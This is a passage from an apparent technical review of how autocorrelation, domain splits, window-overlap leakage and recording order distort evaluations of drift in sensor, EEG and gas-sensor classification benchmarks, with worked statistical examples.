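The p-values above assume that the windows are independent. But windows that overlap by half share half their readings, and even without overlap, a muscle that is slightly tense now will probably be slightly tense a second from now. This similarity between nearby values is called autocorrelation. If a feature has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring windows, and that correlation fades geometrically with distance, the average of 400 windows is only about as precise as the average of 21 independent ones. The accuracy of 55% might then be within the normal range of chance variation.

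An ordinary permutation test gives too many false alarms when neighbouring windows resemble each other. The test repeatedly assigns the labels "early" and "late" to windows at random, recomputes the statistic, and checks how often it is as large as the real one. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, explain that this fails for signals such as EEG because shuffling destroys the resemblance between neighbours. The early and late groups then differ less than they would in a real signal without drift.

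The remedy is to shuffle larger units that are close to independent, such as whole repetitions of a gesture. Suppose someone bends their wrist eight times, resting after each repetition, and each repetition gives 20 windows. Within a repetition, signal strength varies between windows with a standard deviation of 4 microvolts. The table shows the average strength in each repetition for two imaginary recordings, which contain the same eight values in a different order.

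| | Repetitions 1–4 | Repetitions 5–8 | Late minus early | p, shuffling windows | p, shuffling repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording A | 50, 56, 47, 53 | 55, 51, 60, 54 | 3.5 | below 0.0001 | 0.29 |
| Recording B | 47, 50, 51, 53 | 54, 55, 56, 60 | 6.0 | below 0.0001 | 0.03 |

Treating the 160 windows as independent makes both differences look more certain than they are. In recording A, it puts the difference at more than four standard errors. But there are only 70 ways to choose which four of the eight repetitions count as early. In recording A, 20 of these give a difference of at least 3.5 in either direction, so p = 20/70 ≈ 0.29, which is not good evidence of drift. In recording B, only the actual split and the one that swaps early and late give a difference as large as 6, so p = 2/70 ≈ 0.03.

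The same procedure works with MMD or a classifier in place of the difference in means. A classifier also needs different repetitions for training and testing, since otherwise it can succeed by recognising repetitions from its training data. Ravishankar and colleagues found that a decoder can predict when in a session a snippet of EEG was recorded. For the same reason, this is strong evidence of drift only if the test snippets were well separated in time from the training snippets.

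Shuffling whole repetitions shows how little evidence a single recording may hold. Three early and three late repetitions can be arranged in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.1. USC-HAD has five trials of each walking activity per person. Comparing the first two with the last three allows only 10 arrangements and gives the same minimum, however different the trials look. A test for a steady trend can reach a lower p-value, because five trials have 120 possible orders and a perfect rise or fall would give p = 2/120 ≈ 0.017. Researchers could also shuffle trials within each of the 14 people and combine the results, but this would test for drift in the whole group, not in the person in the plot.

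Testing each person separately means running many tests, some of which will come out significant by chance. The forearm dataset in the DIVERSIFY paper has 36 people and six gestures, so testing every combination takes 216 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 11 of them would come out significant even if nobody's signal drifted. A plot of the most striking case is therefore weak evidence of drift unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

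A long, uninterrupted walk has no repetitions to shuffle. For such cases Chwialkowski and colleagues propose a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms in the MMD sum by an artificial random series,

W_t = e^(−1/ℓ) W_{t−1} + √(1 − e^(−2/ℓ)) ε_t,

where the ε_t are independent standard normal numbers. Neighbouring values of W are similar, and ℓ sets how long the similarity lasts. Repeating this with many random series shows how much MMD varies by chance when neighbours resemble each other. Chwialkowski and colleagues proved that the rate of false alarms approaches the chosen level as the recording gets longer, provided that the signal is stationary when there is no drift and its autocorrelation fades fast enough. But if the signal fluctuates over ten minutes and the recording lasts five, that guarantee is of little use. Shuffling has the same weakness, because repetitions a few seconds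 apart may share the same slow fluctuation.

### When a stationary signal looks like drift

A walker might have two styles, relaxed and brisk, with a 1 in 600 chance of switching every second, so that each spell lasts ten minutes on average. This is a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If the walker is equally likely to start in either style, the probability of finding them relaxed at any later time is also one half. As long as the signal within each style does not change, the process is strictly stationary.

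A five-minute recording of this walker will contain no switch 61% of the time, exactly one switch 30% of the time, and more than one 9% of the time. A recording with one switch looks just like an abrupt, lasting change. Suppose the switch comes exactly halfway, and the researcher cuts the recording into ten 30-second blocks and shuffles them. All the relaxed blocks were in one half and all the brisk ones in the other, so the test gives p = 2/252 ≈ 0.008. This correctly shows that the blocks are not interchangeable, but the reason is that the walker's styles last much longer than the blocks. Over ten hours, the same walker would switch about 60 times and usually spend between 37% and 63% of the time in each style, which nobody would call drift. The process is the same in both cases, so whether it looks like drift depends on the length of the recording.

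*A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives examples in which each recording changes over time, but the distribution at each moment, taken across all possible recordings, stays the same. In one, a signal starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and changes sign once, at a random moment. Every recording contains a jump, but the two values are equally likely at every moment. In another, the rule that assigns labels to inputs is replaced by a new random rule every N steps. The distribution of inputs and labels is again the same at every moment, but a classifier that learned one rule does no better than chance, on average, under the next.

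They trace the difficulty to what they call an uncertainty principle. To learn the distribution at one moment, you have to look at a short period around it, and a short period contains little information when neighbouring values are similar. A longer period contains more, but the distribution may change during it.

Neuroscientists have had much the same argument about functional connectivity, the correlation between activity in different brain regions, which seems to vary over time. The survey *Brain Connectivity Studies on Structure-Function Relationships* reports that Liégeois and colleagues re-examined the evidence and pointed out that stationarity concerns the whole ensemble of possible recordings, while researchers compute their statistics from the recordings they have. A brain that switches between a few hidden states can therefore be stationary. The usual tests compare real data with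 artificial data that are stationary, linear and normally distributed, and they found no significant difference for most of the people in that analysis. When a test does find a difference, the data may still be stationary but nonlinear or not normally distributed.

This makes the definition of temporal shift as a change in P_t(x | y, s) ambiguous. The distribution never changes when averaged over everything the walker might have done, but it changes at every switch when conditioned on what the walker did that day. The second reading is the relevant one for a classifier trained on the first few minutes, because a classifier trained only on relaxed walking will fail on brisk walking whether or not the process is stationary in the long run.

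Hinder and colleagues suggest a criterion that fits this purpose better. They call a recording consistent, relative to a chosen set of models, if one model for the whole recording does as well as separate models for its parts. With real data, the comparison must allow for noise, because separate models will always fit random variation a little better. The walker's recording is inconsistent for models that can represent only one style at a time, but consistent for models that can represent both. Whether a change counts as drift therefore depends partly on what the model can handle without retraining.

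### What repeated sessions add

Repeated sessions can separate a change that happens every time from one that occurred once by chance. Hinder and colleagues proved that if one reading is taken at a random time from each of many independent recordings of the same process, the readings behave like ordinary independent data. In such data, drift and non-stationarity are the same thing, apart from moments too rare to matter.

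Suppose a person does 20 sessions of wrist extensions, and the researcher compares the signal's strength in the last minute of each session with its strength in the first. If the signal switches at random between two strengths, it should be stronger at the end in about half of the sessions where the two differ. If fatigue makes the signal stronger, it should be stronger at the end in most sessions. An increase in 17 of 20 sessions would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.003 by a sign test. Autocorrelation within a session no longer matters, because each session counts once. The sessions must still be roughly independent, and they would not be if the person were still tired from the day before.

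This comparison works for changes tied to the start of a session, but it is of little use for slow change from week to week, because each person has only one history. One can still check whether sessions differ more as the time between them grows. For the two-style walker, the correlation between the styles at two moments is 0.37 when they are five minutes apart and practically zero after an hour, so brief recordings made an hour apart differ as much, on average, as recordings made a month apart. With lasting drift, the differences would keep growing. The gait study found growing differences at first, but its classifier then reached 100% accuracy, after which accuracy could no longer show whether the gait was still changing.

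## Why do ready-made domain splits miss changes over time?

Comparing domains will not reveal even a strong change over time if every domain contains the same mix of early and late windows. This is usually the case in benchmarks for wearable sensors, because researchers tend to divide the data by who wore the sensor or where on the body they wore it.

### How researchers build the splits

In the 2022 version of DIVERSIFY, Lu and colleagues numbered the 36 people in the forearm dataset from 0 to 35 and split them into four domains (0–8, 9–17, 18–26 and 27–35). They write in the appendix that they wanted the domains within a dataset to have similar numbers of samples. In the main text they call the division random, but a random draw would almost never produce four unbroken runs of numbers. This hardly matters if the numbering is arbitrary. But if people were numbered in the order they came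 to the laboratory, the groups also differ in recording date, and a change of procedure between dates would look like a difference between people.

Other datasets were divided the same way. WESAD, a dataset of chest-sensor recordings for detecting stress and emotion, has 15 people, split into groups of four, four, four and three. PAMAP2, a dataset of physical activities, has nine people, split into groups of three, two, two and two. Similar sizes keep one domain from dominating the results, but they do not affect whether the windows in a domain follow a single distribution.

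For HAROOD, Lu and colleagues kept these groups and added several other splits. The cross-dataset split treats each of four datasets as one domain, so 61 people share four domain labels. The cross-position split uses DSADS, in which eight people wore sensors on five parts of the body. It divides each window into five smaller ones, one per position, and treats each position as a domain. Every moment of the recording therefore appears once in each domain. If someone moves more slowly towards the end, all five domains contain the same share of slow movement. A change over time can make the domains differ only if it affects the positions differently, as when one strap slips.

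The cross-time split divides the forearm data, PAMAP2 and WESAD into four chronological segments. Such splits are still unusual. HAROOD lists ten earlier methods for sensor-based activity recognition, of which eight were tested across people but only one across time. DIVERSIFY is one of the eight, although it was developed partly because of temporal shift.

A domain split is used in both training and testing, and a fixed split can work well for one and badly for the other. During training, algorithms such as CORAL make sets of windows alike, and the split's labels define those sets. During testing, the split determines which data are new to the model. Lu and colleagues point out that the division of the training data does not affect DIVERSIFY, because the algorithm needs no domain labels. But the test domain was still a fixed group of people, so the scores measure accuracy on new people.

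### Four faults in fixed labels

Suppose someone repeats one gesture for eight minutes, and the sensor strap slips after five. The signal strength jumps from 10 to 16 and stays there. Cutting the recording into quarters puts boundaries at two, four and six minutes, none of which matches the change. The quarters average 10, 10, 13 and 16, so the third looks like an intermediate state that never existed.

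This misplaced boundary also makes the test unreliable. Whichever quarter the researcher holds out, the other three contain windows from both before and after the slip. All four test runs may give high accuracy, even if a classifier trained only on the first five minutes would fail on the last three. A single cut at five minutes would have revealed this failure, but the researcher could not have known in advance where to make it.

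Ready-made splits can also merge several distributions into one domain, as the third quarter does. Splits by person do this on a larger scale. If each person's signal for a gesture changes once during the recording, a domain of nine people can contain 18 distributions for that gesture. CORAL matches domains to each other, so it doesn't directly reduce differences within a domain.

In one experiment, Lu and colleagues trained on one person's data and tested on another's. They could not run CORAL or DANN, because both need more than one training domain and one person's data made up a single domain. DANN, for example, learns features from which a second network cannot tell the domains apart. The person's early and late windows might have served as two domains, but a split by person gives them the same domain label.

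A split can also divide one distribution among several domains, as happens with the first two quarters of the eight-minute recording. Lu and colleagues give the example of three people whose data follow only two distributions. Putting the two people who share a distribution in different domains does little harm in training, since an algorithm that makes domains alike has little to change. It does more harm in testing, because if one of them is the test subject and the other remains in the training data, the test is a poor measure of how the classifier handles an unfamiliar distribution.

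Finally, the signal can change while its domain label stays fixed, because a person's label never changes and a time-based label changes only at the cuts. Suppose a signal's strength rises steadily by 3 units over an hour and the first cut comes at 15 minutes. Windows from minutes 14 and 16 get different labels though they differ by only 0.1 on average, while windows from minutes 1 and 14 share a label though they differ by 0.65. Time-based labels can also give the same state different labels when it recurs. For example, a muscle that has recovered after a rest gets a new label even if its signal is back where it started.

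A better score from an algorithm that uses domain labels is weak evidence that the labels mark real differences in distribution. In the extended DIVERSIFY paper, Lu and colleagues gave competing methods random domain labels in experiments on detecting unfamiliar classes. Random groups differ only by chance, so their labels contain no information about people or time. On the forearm data, CORAL still averaged 76.5% accuracy on the familiar gestures, compared with 70.1% for ERM. Making the groups alike may have helped by discouraging the network from fitting noise, or CORAL's extra setting may have given the researchers more room for tuning.

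### How a shared drift cancels out

A simple model shows why groups of people can look alike when their signals are changing. Let a feature of the signal be

x = m_y + b_s + 3τ + noise,

where m_y is the average for gesture y, b_s is a constant offset for person s, and τ runs from 0 at the start of the session to 1 at the end. The offsets vary between people with a standard deviation of 2, and the drift adds 3 by the end. Everyone performs every gesture equally often throughout the session.

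In the early half of the session the drift averages 0.75, and in the late half it averages 2.25, so the halves differ by 1.5. Two individual people differ by more than this, about 2.26 on average if the offsets are normally distributed. But in a group of n people, high and low offsets partly cancel. The average offset of a group has a standard deviation of 2/√n, and the difference between two groups has a standard deviation of 2√2/√n. The average size of a normally distributed difference is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap between two groups is therefore

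4/√(πn),

which is 0.75 for groups of nine. The split by person makes the larger source of variation look half as large as the drift.

The drift raises the average of every group by 1.5 and spreads each group's values out by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the gap CORAL measures when it compares the groups' means and covariances. If a network has one feature that depends heavily on the person and another that depends heavily on the time, CORAL will push the network to change the first feature but not the second.

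GroupDRO, which weights domains by their error, also misses this kind of change. If a classifier's error rate is 5% in the early half and 35% in the late half for every group, each group's overall error rate is 20%, so GroupDRO does not give the late windows more weight.

Ordinary training may still handle this drift, because the training data include late windows from other people. This helps accuracy, but the benchmark then never tests how a model performs when it has seen no late windows. That happens when someone calibrates a device in the first few minutes and then keeps using it.

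The cancellation is complete only if everyone drifts in the same way. Individual differences in drift show up between groups, but averaging shrinks them, as it does the offsets. A chronological split that pools everyone can also hide them. If half the people's signals rise by 3 and the other half's fall by 3, the early and late averages are the same even though every signal has changed. The spread of the pooled values would change, but comparing averages would not show this.

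### Distances between people and between periods

Lu and colleagues measured the distance between domains in HAROOD using MMD and other measures. They computed MMD directly on normalized windows because no standard pretrained network exists to extract features from these signals. The table gives the average MMD between domains for the three datasets that have both kinds of split. Standardizing subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while min-max scaling maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1.

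| Dataset | People per group | Standardized: between groups | Standardized: between periods | Min-max: between groups | Min-max: between periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm EMG | 9 | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.177 | 0.316 |
| WESAD | 3 or 4 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.241 | 0.314 |
| PAMAP2 | 2 or 3 | 0.039 | 0.026 | 0.437 | 0.483 |

With standardized data, the distance between periods is more than eight times the distance between groups of people for EMG, and more than twice that distance for WESAD. For PAMAP2, the groups are farther apart than the periods. With min-max scaling, the periods are farther apart than the groups in all three datasets, but only by about 10% for PAMAP2.

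Lu and colleagues also report the earth mover's distance, the minimum "work" needed to turn one distribution into another. Under both normalizations, the periods are further apart than the groups for EMG and WESAD, but for PAMAP2 the groups are about twice as far apart as the periods. So the result for EMG and WESAD does not depend on the choice of measure, while for PAMAP2 neither the periods nor the groups are consistently further apart.

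These figures support the claim that splits by person miss change over time, at least for two of the datasets. They are much weaker evidence that time matters more than who the person is, for several reasons.

The most important is the size of the groups. MMD between groups shrinks with averaging much as the difference in means does. If people are random draws from a population and each contributes the same number of windows, then for a fixed kernel

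E[MMD²(group, group)] = (1/n) · E[MMD²(person, person)].

The squared distance between groups of nine should therefore be a ninth of the squared distance between individuals. If the table gives plain MMD, undoing the averaging would raise the standardized EMG figure from 0.007 to about 0.02, still well below the distance between periods. If the table gives squared MMD, it would rise to about 0.066, and two individuals would be about as far apart as two periods.

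The order of the datasets also fits this explanation. Time looks most important for EMG, which has the largest groups, and least important for PAMAP2, which has the smallest. The simple model gives the same pattern without any change in the drift or in the people. Cutting its session into quarters, as in HAROOD, gives periods that are 1.25 apart on average. This is how far apart the groups would be:

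| People per group | Average gap between groups | Dataset with groups of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | none of the three |
| 2 | 1.60 | PAMAP2 |
| 4 | 1.13 | WESAD |
| 9 | 0.75 | Forearm EMG |

People seem to matter more than time with groups of two, but less with groups of four or nine. Group size could account for much of this pattern, but it may not be the whole explanation, because three datasets would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and they also differ in sensors and tasks.

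Group averaging may also explain why the original domains overlap so much in the 2022 DIVERSIFY work. Lu and colleagues mapped the forearm EMG windows in two dimensions, and points from the different groups of people were mixed together. They also compared the groups in PAMAP2 using H-divergence, which is based on how well the best classifier from a given family can separate two domains. The groups of people were closer together than the domains their algorithm found. This comparison somewhat favors the algorithm, which looks for domains that are far apart, but the overlap on the map suggests that the fixed groups captured little of the variation in the EMG data.

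Normalization changes how much each part of the signal contributes to the distance. Min-max scaling depends on the two most extreme values, so a single spike can squeeze all the other readings into a narrow range. Standardizing is less sensitive to one spike. The choice matters most when channels have different units or ranges, as the 27 channels in each PAMAP2 window do. MMD also depends on the scale of its kernel, so the standardized and min-max figures can't be compared. Lu and colleagues describe min-max scaling as the preprocessing for their classifiers on the forearm data, so the ratio of 1.8 is more relevant to those classifiers than the ratio of 8.

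A distance between periods can also arise without any temporal shift in the strict sense, because the measurements pool all classes. Suppose the signal from a fist is on average 6 units stronger than the signal from a relaxed hand. If 60% of the early windows and 40% of the late ones are fists, the averages of the two periods differ by 1.2 units even if neither gesture has changed. This problem affects splits by person less when everyone does the same activities for about the same time.

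This could happen with PAMAP2. The appendix to HAROOD describes only sorting the windows by time and cutting them into four equal parts, and does not mention balancing the classes. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *PAMAP2 Physical Activity Monitoring*, the participants followed a data collection protocol, so splitting by time alone could put some activities mostly or entirely in one part.

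It seems unlikely that most test windows in the PAMAP2 cross-time test came from activities missing from the training data, because ordinary training reached about 89% accuracy. The researchers may have split each activity into periods separately. A milder imbalance in activities could still inflate the distances between periods, and computing the distances within each class would show whether it does.

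Slow random fluctuations are a less likely explanation for the forearm data if each quarter pools all 36 people, because most of the fluctuations would cancel out across the group. A large remaining distance suggests a cause that many people shared, such as similar fatigue or the same order of gestures. The published averages can't distinguish fatigue from gesture order.

Nor did the greater distance between periods come with lower accuracy. Ordinary training scored almost the same on the two EMG splits.

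### The case for splitting by person

Many systems have to work for people who contributed no training data, and testing on held-out people checks this directly. Lu and colleagues give the example of a detector for falls among the elderly. Making large numbers of elderly people fall to collect training data would be neither feasible nor ethical, so developers have to train the detector on data from other people. Testing it on later recordings of those same people would not show whether it works for the elderly.

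Person labels are also reliable in that researchers know who wore the sensor, whereas they usually have to guess when a strap slipped or a muscle began to tire. They can split the data by person without using an algorithm to find the boundaries or choosing where to put them. Differences between people are often large, as in the wristband data from Kaifosh, Reardon and colleagues.

Averaging within groups harms the test much less than it harms the training labels. In the simple model, the average of nine test subjects is close to the average of the training subjects, but each test subject still has an unfamiliar offset with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier has to handle all nine offsets, so the test can be hard even when the distance between the groups is small. Accuracy averaged over the nine new users can hide one for whom the system fails, but reporting accuracy for each person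 would solve that without changing the split.

Grouping also saves a lot of computing. Lu and colleagues did 60 training runs for each held-out domain, running 20 combinations of settings three times each. On the forearm data, holding out four groups of people in turn takes 240 runs per algorithm and network type, while holding out each of the 36 people separately would take 2,160. The whole benchmark already required training 88,320 networks.

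Researchers don't have to use the same groups for training as for testing. They could hold out nine people and still give CORAL a separate domain label for each of the other 27, or for the early and late parts of each person's recording. Smaller domains would reduce the averaging, but each would contain fewer windows, making its mean and covariance harder to estimate.

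## When do test scores mislead because of how the data were divided or recorded?

Researchers often cut recordings into windows, shuffle them and hold some back for testing. A test window may then be nearly a copy of a training window, and this leakage raises the score. Holding out all of a person's recordings keeps their windows out of the training data, but many published scores come from tests that don't do this.

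The way data are recorded can also confound time with class. If experimenters record one class in the morning and another in the afternoon, a classifier can succeed just by telling morning from afternoon. Splitting the data differently removes leakage but often not this confounding, because the classes were still recorded at different times.

### Leakage between overlapping windows

The forearm data are divided into windows of 200 readings that start 100 readings apart, so each window except the first and last shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. If a random 80% of the windows go into the training set and the rest are held out, the chance that both neighbours of a held-out window are also held out is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The other 96% of held-out windows share at least half their readings with the training set. For 64% of all held-out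 windows (0.8 × 0.8), both neighbours are in the training set, so the training data contain every reading in the window.

The shared readings sit at a different position in the neighbouring window, but this does little to prevent leakage. Many classifiers use averages and other summaries, and the averages of two half-overlapping windows would have a correlation of 0.5 even if every reading were independent noise. Convolutional networks detect the same short patterns at every position. Windows that don't overlap can also leak, because of the same autocorrelation that distorts significance tests.

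Leakage hides temporal shift because the classifier is tested only on windows recorded close in time to its training windows. At 1,000 readings per second, 96% of the held-out windows start a tenth of a second before or after a training window. The signal could change completely over ten minutes without lowering the score, since the training data contain labelled examples from every stage of the change.

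If researchers draw the test set this way, the published score is too high. If they draw only the validation set this way, the test score still fairly measures the chosen model, but they may choose the wrong model. Lu and colleagues tested DIVERSIFY on held-out people, but they split the remaining data 8:2 for training and validation. If they drew that split at random, information would have leaked between the two sets.

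For example, a setting that encourages memorization might score 98% on leaked validation windows and 70% on new people, while a setting that discourages it scores 95% and 74%. The researchers choose the first setting because its validation score is higher, so they report 70% when the method could have achieved 74%. The loss from leakage is probably smaller in practice. In HAROOD, the gap between oracle selection and training-domain validation is nearly 2 points, and that includes every cause of poor selection, not just leakage.

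### How much leakage can add

In *Let's (not) stick together*, Hammerla and Plötz (2015) examined cross-validation in activity recognition, where researchers divide the windows into several parts and test on each part in turn. They developed an alternative that avoids the dependence between adjacent windows and compared it with random cross-validation on two datasets. Scores were significantly lower with the alternative across a variety of features and classifiers. They dropped most for long, repetitive activities, as one would expect, because random cross-validation gives each test window from a long walk many similar training windows.

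*Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2024) lists 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that cut sensor data into sliding windows and then split the windows at random. One study used windows of 20 to 90 seconds and started a new one every second, so neighbouring windows overlapped by at least 95%.

Tello and colleagues also measured the effect on three datasets by comparing a random split with a grouped one, which keeps all the windows from one day or one person on the same side. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

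| Dataset | Random split | Grouped split | Kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN (sensors in a home) | 93.5% | 55.6% | Each day |
| PAMAP2 (worn sensors) | 89.4% | 81.6% | Each person |
| MHEALTH (worn sensors) | 98.0% | 81.6% | Each person |

MILAN is the most useful of the three because the home stays the same and only the day changes. Each window contains 30 sensor events, and a new window starts at every event, so consecutive windows share 29 events. The classifier recognised when someone was taking morning or evening medicines with at least 88% accuracy under the random split and less than 10% under the grouped split. Both activities are rare and happen in the same room. Random splitting puts windows from one occasion of taking medicine in both the training and test sets, so the classifier only has to recognise that occasion.

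The 38-point drop may reflect temporal shift as well as leakage. Grouping by day removes the near-copies from the training data, along with every other example from that day. If the residents' habits differ between days, some of the drop is real temporal shift that the random split had hidden. Excluding only the windows close to each test window would separate the two effects.

The results for worn sensors are harder to interpret because each grouped test used only two people, and the leakage and the person changed at the same time. The grouped scores for PAMAP2 and MHEALTH also match to two decimal places on both measures that Tello and colleagues report. This would be unlikely for different people and activities, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.

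Several of the 18 studies also tested on held-out people, found lower scores, and attributed the drop entirely to differences between people. Tello and colleagues object that this explanation overlooks leakage. In *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019) likewise warn that random cross-validation may overestimate performance because windows from the same person are correlated.

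*Top In The Lab, Flop In The Field?* (2018) helps to separate these effects. It describes a classifier for eight travel activities. On data from one person who carried the sensor in a fixed position, the average F1 score was 96% with a random split and 84% with backtesting, which normally means training on earlier data and testing on later data. On other people, the score fell to 61%. So 12 points of the 35-point drop, about a third, appeared without any change of person. Those 12 points again combine the removal of near-copies with any real change over time.

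Leakage can also make a temporal shift look larger than it is if the inflated score is used as the baseline, as it may have been in the motor imagery study by Ma and colleagues.

### When time gives away the class

Suppose an experimenter records each of K gestures in its own block. If the average reading for gesture k is m_k and the drift during its block adds d_k, the recorded average for the block is

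m_k + d_k.

The data show only the sum of the drift and the differences between gestures. Large differences between gestures with no drift would give the same averages as identical gestures with a large drift. More windows from the same blocks don't help, because each new window contains the same sum.

A classifier can therefore do well with a signal that contains no information about the gesture. Imagine a sensor that responds only to its own temperature and warms up steadily during each session. The experimenter records a relaxed hand in the first half and a fist in the second. A classifier learns that cool means "relaxed" and warm means "fist". Its accuracy depends entirely on the choice of test data:

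| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of the session | The other 20% | About 100% |
| The whole session | A later session, same order | About 100% |
| The whole session | A later session, random order | About 50% |
| The whole session | A later session, reverse order | About 0% |
| First half of the session | Second half | 0% |

The random-order result of 50% is correct, because the sensor's readings contain no information about the hand. A chronological test can give a score that is too high or too low. Testing on a later session with the same gesture order makes the task look solved, because the drift repeats along with the gestures. If the session is instead cut in half, the task looks impossible because the training data contain no fists, and even a better sensor would fail.

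Testing on new people doesn't remove this problem if everyone performs the activities in the same order. Fatigue, drying gel and warming sensors can affect many people in similar ways, so a classifier that has learned to associate signs of fatigue with gesture six may do well even on people who weren't in its training data. *Investigating (re)current state-of-the-art in human activity recognition datasets* raises the related question of how far popular datasets contain unwanted temporal dependencies that help networks score highly.

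### EEG recordings with one block per class

The best-known dispute over this kind of confounding concerns an EEG dataset by Spampinato and colleagues. Six people looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes, for half a second each. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in one 25-second block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network identified the class from the EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. They used 80% of the photographs for training, so each test photograph came from the same block as about 40 training photographs.

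Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed these data in *Training on the test set?* and made new recordings of one person looking at the same photographs. In one recording, each class had its own block, as in the original. In another, the photographs came in random order, still in 40 blocks of 50. The table shows their results for a linear classifier (a support vector machine) and a convolutional network when slow drift was not filtered out.

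| Recording and labels | Linear classifier | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, original split | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Original data, tested on a person left out of training | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| New data, one class per block | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| New data, random order, true labels | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| New data, random order, one arbitrary label per block | 100.0% | 95.4% |

The failure on new people is weak evidence by itself, because EEG differs a lot between people, but the last row is much stronger evidence. Each of those blocks contained a mixture of classes, and Li and colleagues gave all the photographs in a block the same meaningless label. Both classifiers still recovered the labels almost perfectly, so they must have recognised the block rather than the photographs. On the original data, the original network also reached 92.9% accuracy from a single millisecond of EEG taken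 at a random moment, which is hardly long enough to follow the brain's response to a picture.

When Li and colleagues filtered slow changes, those below 14 Hz, out of the original data, the original network's accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%. Accuracy this far above chance still doesn't show that the network was using information about the photographs. In the filtered new recordings, the convolutional network reached 60.5% when each block contained one class and 47.7% when the block labels were arbitrary, so most of its accuracy did not depend on the photographs in a block sharing a class.

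Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues defended the dataset in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They agreed that the original analysis had mistakenly used unfiltered data and that slow drift had inflated the result. But they reported that their best network still reached 48.8% accuracy on frequencies between 55 and 95 Hz, and argued that such fast activity is unlikely to carry slow drift.

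Palazzo and colleagues also tested their networks on recordings from the blank screens between blocks. If drift revealed the class, the networks should have assigned each blank stretch to the class just before or just after it. They did so 3.8% to 9.1% of the time, when guessing would give 5%. In the main test of a new random-order experiment, which pooled all six people, accuracy with arbitrary block labels was at most 11.4%. Palazzo and colleagues describe this as up to 9 points above chance, but with 20 blocks guessing would give 5%, so the excess is nearer 6 points. When they kept only frequencies between 14 and 70 Hz, as Li and colleagues had, the highest accuracy was 15.8% with pooled data and 19.6% with a separate classifier for each person.

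They attributed the audit's much higher scores to sessions of more than 23 minutes with no reported breaks, arguing that inattentive viewers would produce little signal apart from drift. They also objected to using a separate classifier for each person, since drift follows a different course in each person and pooling data across people should make it harder to exploit. They were responding to a later version of the audit, which had more recordings. By their account, its convolutional network scored 53.4% with one class per block and 53.3% with arbitrary labels.

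The reply makes a reasonable case that drift was weaker in the original recordings than in those of Li and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the 48.8% comes from seeing the photographs. A filter removes slow changes in voltage but not slow changes in the strength of fast activity. For example, muscle tension in the forehead or jaw produces fast signals and could stay at one level for a whole block. The blank-screen test could miss this if the activity changes when the photographs stop. Pooling is not a reliable safeguard either, because the original analysis pooled all six people and drift still inflated its score.

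Every network that Palazzo and colleagues tried performed at chance when the photographs were shown in random order and the labels were true. They think this is because the random order suppresses the brain's response. That may be right, but it means the only successful results come from recordings in which each class was shown in its own block. Guessing would score 2.5%, so 48.8% would be impressive if it held up on a second block of each class, recorded at another time.

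### A gas dataset recorded in batches

Chemical gas sensors drift strongly, so the order of recording matters even more for them. In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) examined a dataset that Vergara and colleagues had published in 2013. It contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. Vergara and colleagues described a random order, which readers could take to include the choice of gas. But the recording times in the file names show that the experimenters measured the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, and never alternated them from one trial to the next.

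Each trial lasted 260 seconds, and the gas entered the tunnel after 20 seconds. Dennler and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a random 80% of the trials, using a tenth of a second from each, and tested it on the rest. Using only the first tenth of a second, the classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy, about 20 seconds before the gas entered the tunnel. The sensors' resting level had drifted enough over the months to distinguish one batch from another.

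The standard correction is to subtract each sensor's reading at the start of the trial. This necessarily brought accuracy down to chance at the first moment, but accuracy was clearly above chance again by five seconds. The resting level also drifts within a trial, and the pattern of drift differed between batches, so the corrected readings still contained information about when they were recorded.

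Dennler and colleagues then tested a cleaner subset of the data. They chose three gases recorded close together in time, dropped the most affected sensor, and used a sensor board that had drifted less. Without correction, accuracy was about 75% before the gas arrived and barely changed afterwards. With correction, it stayed just above the chance level of 33% until the gas was released, then rose to slightly more than 60%, which is the pattern a valid test should show. That 60% is far below the near-100% score on all ten gases, even though three gases should be easier to tell apart than ten. It may be somewhat low because the chosen board stood to one side of the airflow and probably received less gas.

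The audit identified 17 publications whose reported accuracy may be too high because of this flaw. Jordi Fonollosa, who co-wrote the audit, had also helped to create the dataset. The audit praises Vergara and colleagues for publishing the raw recordings with their times, without which nobody could have found the problem. The data remain useful for other questions, such as estimating the distance to a gas source from the turbulence of the plume.

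A chronological split would not make the data usable for gas recognition. With training on the early months and testing on the later ones, the test data could include gases absent from the training data, as in the last row of the temperature example. A low score would then look like severe drift even if the sensors had not drifted.

### Predicting electricity prices by repeating the last answer

A record's time can also reveal its class when nobody has arranged the data in blocks. The Electricity dataset, a popular test for classifiers that adapt to drift, contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales. The task is to predict whether the price will go up or down. In the usual test, the classifier predicts the label of each record, then receives the true label and updates before predicting the next one.

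Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tried a rule that ignores all the input data and repeats the last true label. The price went down in 58% of the records. If the labels were independent, the rule would be right with probability

0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 0.51.

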